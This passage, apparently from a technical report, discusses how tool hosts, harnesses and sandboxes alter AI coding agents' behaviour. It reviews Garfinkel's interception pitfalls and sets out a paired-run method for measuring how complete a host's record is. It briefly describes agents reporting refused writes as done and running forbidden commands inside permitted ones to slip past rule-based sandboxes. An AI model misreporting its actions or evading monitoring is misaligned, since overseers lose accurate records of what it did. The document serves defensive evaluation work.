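Even with full coverage, a mediated agent may work under different conditions. The model chooses tools by reading their names and descriptions, and a host may prefix those names with a server's name or replace the harness's own shell with an MCP tool. A model trained with the original tool may use the replacement less well. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), which compares three harnesses, left each one's native tools, automatic file loading and retry logic unchanged because it treats them as part of the comparison. A host that removes any of these somewhat changes the agent being tested.

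A directly invoked agent may have an interactive terminal, where it can answer a program's prompts. It may also be able to read a long build's output as it arrives and stop the build after the first error. Many hosts return output only when the command ends, so a program that prompts "Continue?" may wait until the time limit. In agentvfs, the limit is 300 seconds by default, so a test suite that takes six minutes would fail behind the host but pass without it. The agent might then try to fix code that already works. However, the host's list of changed files may help the agent, as it did in the YoloFS experiment.

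Sandboxing can change how a command behaves. On Linux, Zed normally empties the temporary folder `/tmp` between sandboxed commands, so a script that saves a file there for the next command to use will fail. Programs that ignore the proxy setting, such as the remote-login tool SSH, may not work even after the user has approved the destination. The Linux setup that Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes hides the user's Amazon credentials, so a sandboxed command that tries to read them gets "No such file or directory" instead of a permission error. An agent might conclude that the user has no account and try to create one.

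In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, two of the three harnesses gave the agent a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grading software used. Because of this mismatch, the grader crashed in 13 trials after the agent rebuilt a component. A tester who read only the scores could have blamed the model for these failures.

Permission prompts are hard to reproduce. A coding agent's own harness may prompt the user before deleting a file, but a tester who wants 500 unattended runs has to switch the prompts off or have a program answer them. If the program always approves, the test removes a safeguard that real users would have. If both the host and the harness show prompts, a real user is prompted twice. For external agents in Zed, the editor's permissions may apply to the tools it forwards, but the agent controls what happens with its native tools.

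A host may also change the order and speed of calls. An agent that normally reads a ticket and two payments in parallel may have to wait for each reply if the host handles calls one at a time. Added delay matters most when runs have a time limit. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* allowed 900 seconds per trial. With 60 tool calls, a delay of half a second per call would use about 3% of that limit, but a simulator that took five seconds to write each reply would use a third of it. The delay might then cause failures that look like a lack of ability in the agent.

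Billing can differ even when the agent is the same. Zed reported that Anthropic was moving some subscription use of its agent software to a separate, limited credit system from 15 June. Zed estimated that this made heavy use of Claude Code through ACP 15 to 30 times as expensive. Developers could still run Claude Code in Zed's terminal on their existing subscription. A tester might respond by choosing a cheaper model or a lower usage limit for the mediated runs, which would then differ from the direct runs in more than the host.

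### One model on two harnesses

How a harness manages the model's context can matter more than any of these differences. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses on a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, where the model has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which carries forward the notes the model saves, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

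Those two results are the best for each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The gap between the harnesses varies even more when both use the same setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

This test shows that the same model can succeed or fail depending on what information the surrounding software retains for it. It doesn't predict how much a host would change the support agent's refunds, because it doesn't test writes and neither harness is a tool host. A proxy that only relays tool calls doesn't change the model's conversation, so it should not have this kind of effect. The risk arises if the developer has to replace the agent's own harness to install the host.

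OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

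An agent can also behave differently when it runs through another program. Zed (2026) did not enable context compaction for external agents until its 14 October release. Before then, an agent running through Zed may have handled the history of a long session differently from the same agent in a terminal.

Comparisons of harnesses on ordinary coding tasks find much smaller effects on success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Even a share that small can correspond to a noticeable difference in success rates. If half of all runs succeed and the runs are split evenly between two harnesses, a gap of *d* between their success rates explains a share *d*² of the variation, so 0.3% corresponds to a gap of about 5.5 percentage points. One model in the benchmark, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse on one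 harness than on the other two.

Changing the harness can also change a model's behaviour while its success rate stays steady. *ShellBench* (2026) compared eleven models across five harnesses and found that the choice of harness had little overall effect on how many tasks they passed. In Claude Code, however, the models made 59% more tool calls on average than their own averages across harnesses, and the three OpenAI models made 144 to 184% more. For a tool host, each extra call is another chance for an unwanted write. A shop that compared only the share of tickets resolved might conclude that two setups were equivalent when one attempted far more actions.

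No published study appears to have run the same agent on the same tasks both directly and behind a host with virtual writes. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) comes close. It compares tool use through MCP with tool use from the command line, across seven harnesses and five models, and reaches the conclusion in its title. But it uses a single software task and does not virtualise writes. Iannillo and colleagues compared runs with and without a pass-through proxy, which isolates the effect of interception, but the real tools supplied the replies.

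### Garfinkel's five failures

Interception caused both kinds of problem long before language models. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described the faults he and his colleagues found while building Janus, a program that restricted other programs by checking their requests to the kernel. He grouped them into five classes, all of which still apply in some form.

Janus sometimes replicated the operating system's state incorrectly. It kept its own record of each network connection's type, but a program could change the type without the record being updated. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and other people reviewed it, yet nobody noticed the fault for several years. Garfinkel's remedy was to ask the kernel for the current state instead of keeping a copy. A host with virtual writes can't follow that advice fully, because the payment provider has no record of a virtual refund.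 The host has to keep its own state, so this kind of error is a greater danger for a tool host than it was for Janus.

Garfinkel's next class covers indirect paths to a resource. A sandbox may restrict the normal way to open a file but leave open a path through another process that will fetch the file on request. Modern agents have more such helpers, including language servers and local MCP servers. Zed closes one of these paths by preventing sandboxed commands from opening the connections that programs on the same machine use to communicate.

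Race conditions arise when something changes between the check and the action. Janus could approve a request for one file, and another process could then point the same name to a different file before the kernel opened it. Zed designed its sandbox to detect this and refuse to run the command. For Windows files that an agent reaches through Linux, Zed says it can't guarantee the check, though its developers failed to exploit the weakness in their own tests. A tool host can avoid one version of the problem by forwarding its own copy of the call it checked. Janus did much the same by copying a request's arguments into protected memory. But the record the call refers to can still change, as when a colleague refunds the lamp while the agent's refund is waiting.

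The fourth class is a badly chosen subset of a complex interface. Garfinkel examined three increasingly strict rules about symbolic links and showed that each could be bypassed. Rules that match the text of shell commands have the same weakness, since an agent can run a forbidden command from inside a permitted one. The problem is much smaller for a host that offers ten structured tools and no shell, because a developer can examine each tool's arguments.

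Finally, denying a request can have side effects. Some programs start with full powers and ask the kernel to reduce them. When Janus denied that request, many programs did not notice and carried on with full powers, so the denial made them less safe. On Solaris, Janus could report a denial only as an interruption, so some programs retried the same request forever. Language-model agents read error messages more flexibly, but they also retry calls that can't succeed, and in the Era benchmark many reported a refused write as done.

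Garfinkel's answer to this last problem was virtualisation, which meant giving the program its own copy of the resource wherever possible. He preferred this to denying access because the program could continue normally. His argument directly supports virtual writes, although his examples were files and user identities, which are easier to copy than a payment provider. The wider subject is still far from settled, and *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) proposes solutions to the pitfalls of intercepting system calls.

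### Measuring both gaps with paired runs

No published figure exists for either gap, so an operator has to measure both for a particular agent and host. The operator runs each task at least twice from the same starting point, once directly and once through the host, and keeps a separate record of what happened.

1. Build a disposable environment in which the direct agent's writes can do no harm. For the shop, this means a fresh virtual machine, vendors' test accounts, decoy customers and no live credentials. Block every connection except those to the test services and the model provider.
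2. Keep everything except the host the same, including the model and harness versions, the instructions, the data, the time limit and the answers to permission prompts. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* offers a useful list of what to hold constant. Write down any difference that the host makes unavoidable, such as a changed tool name.
3. Install an independent record in both conditions, combining a kernel monitor, a network log, the services' own logs and a comparison of files before and after. Keep it where the agent can't change it.
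4. Run the tasks in random order and reset everything between runs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* does this with one script, which restores the test project, chooses the harness and model, starts the agent and calls the checker.
5. Add a third condition in which the host passes every call to the test services. Comparing direct runs with these shows the effect of interception, and comparing these with the virtual runs shows the effect of the virtual replies.
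6. Run some tasks twice in the direct condition to find out how much the results vary without any host.
7. Continue recording after the agent exits, so that late processes and scheduled jobs have time to act.
8. Match each effect in the independent record with the host's record, and have somebody who doesn't know the condition grade the agent's behaviour.

The independent record needs testing too. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* counted model calls at a proxy so that the count would include work a harness passed to another agent. Yet two of its configurations used a subscription login that bypassed the proxy. A tester can check the record by having a script make a known, harmless change through each route in the coverage list and confirming that every change appears. Tools on the provider's servers need a separate check, because no local monitor can record what they do.

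Suppose the independent record of the mediated runs contains 1,000 effects and the host's record accounts for 920 of them, for a coverage of 92%. If the named tools produced 900 of the effects and the host recorded all of those, it recorded only 20 of the 100 from child processes. Overall coverage would fall quickly for an agent that did more of its work in scripts, so the tester should report coverage separately for each route.

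Suppose the shop runs 200 tasks in each condition. The direct agent refunds the wrong payment in 24 tasks (*D* = 12%). The mediated agent does so in 16 (*M* = 8%), of which the host's record shows 12 (*H* = 6%). The record therefore understates the direct agent's error rate by six percentage points. Four of those points come from a lack of equivalence, because the mediated agent makes fewer errors, and two come from incomplete coverage, because the host doesn't record all of them.

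Pairing helps the tester judge whether the four-point gap could be due to chance. Ten tasks went wrong in both conditions, so they don't help measure the difference. Fourteen went wrong only in the direct run and six only in the mediated run. If the host made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The 95% interval for the equivalence gap runs from roughly −0.3 to 8.3 points, so the shop can't rule out that the host had no effect or that it had a large one. The shop would need about 960 pairs to estimate the gap to within two points, assuming one pair in ten disagreed.

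The repeated direct runs also help show how much of the disagreement between direct and mediated runs is ordinary variation. If two direct runs of the same task disagree 9% of the time, ordinary variation accounts for most of the 10% disagreement between direct and mediated runs. If two direct runs disagree only 2% of the time, the host is changing outcomes, even if the overall rates match because it causes as many mistakes as it prevents.

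Because the direct runs use test accounts, the procedure measures only the effect of the host, not every difference between the test and production. The results also apply only to the versions tested. A harness update may add a built-in tool that the host has never handled, or start running an existing one on the provider's servers. After such a change, the tester should repeat at least the coverage check.
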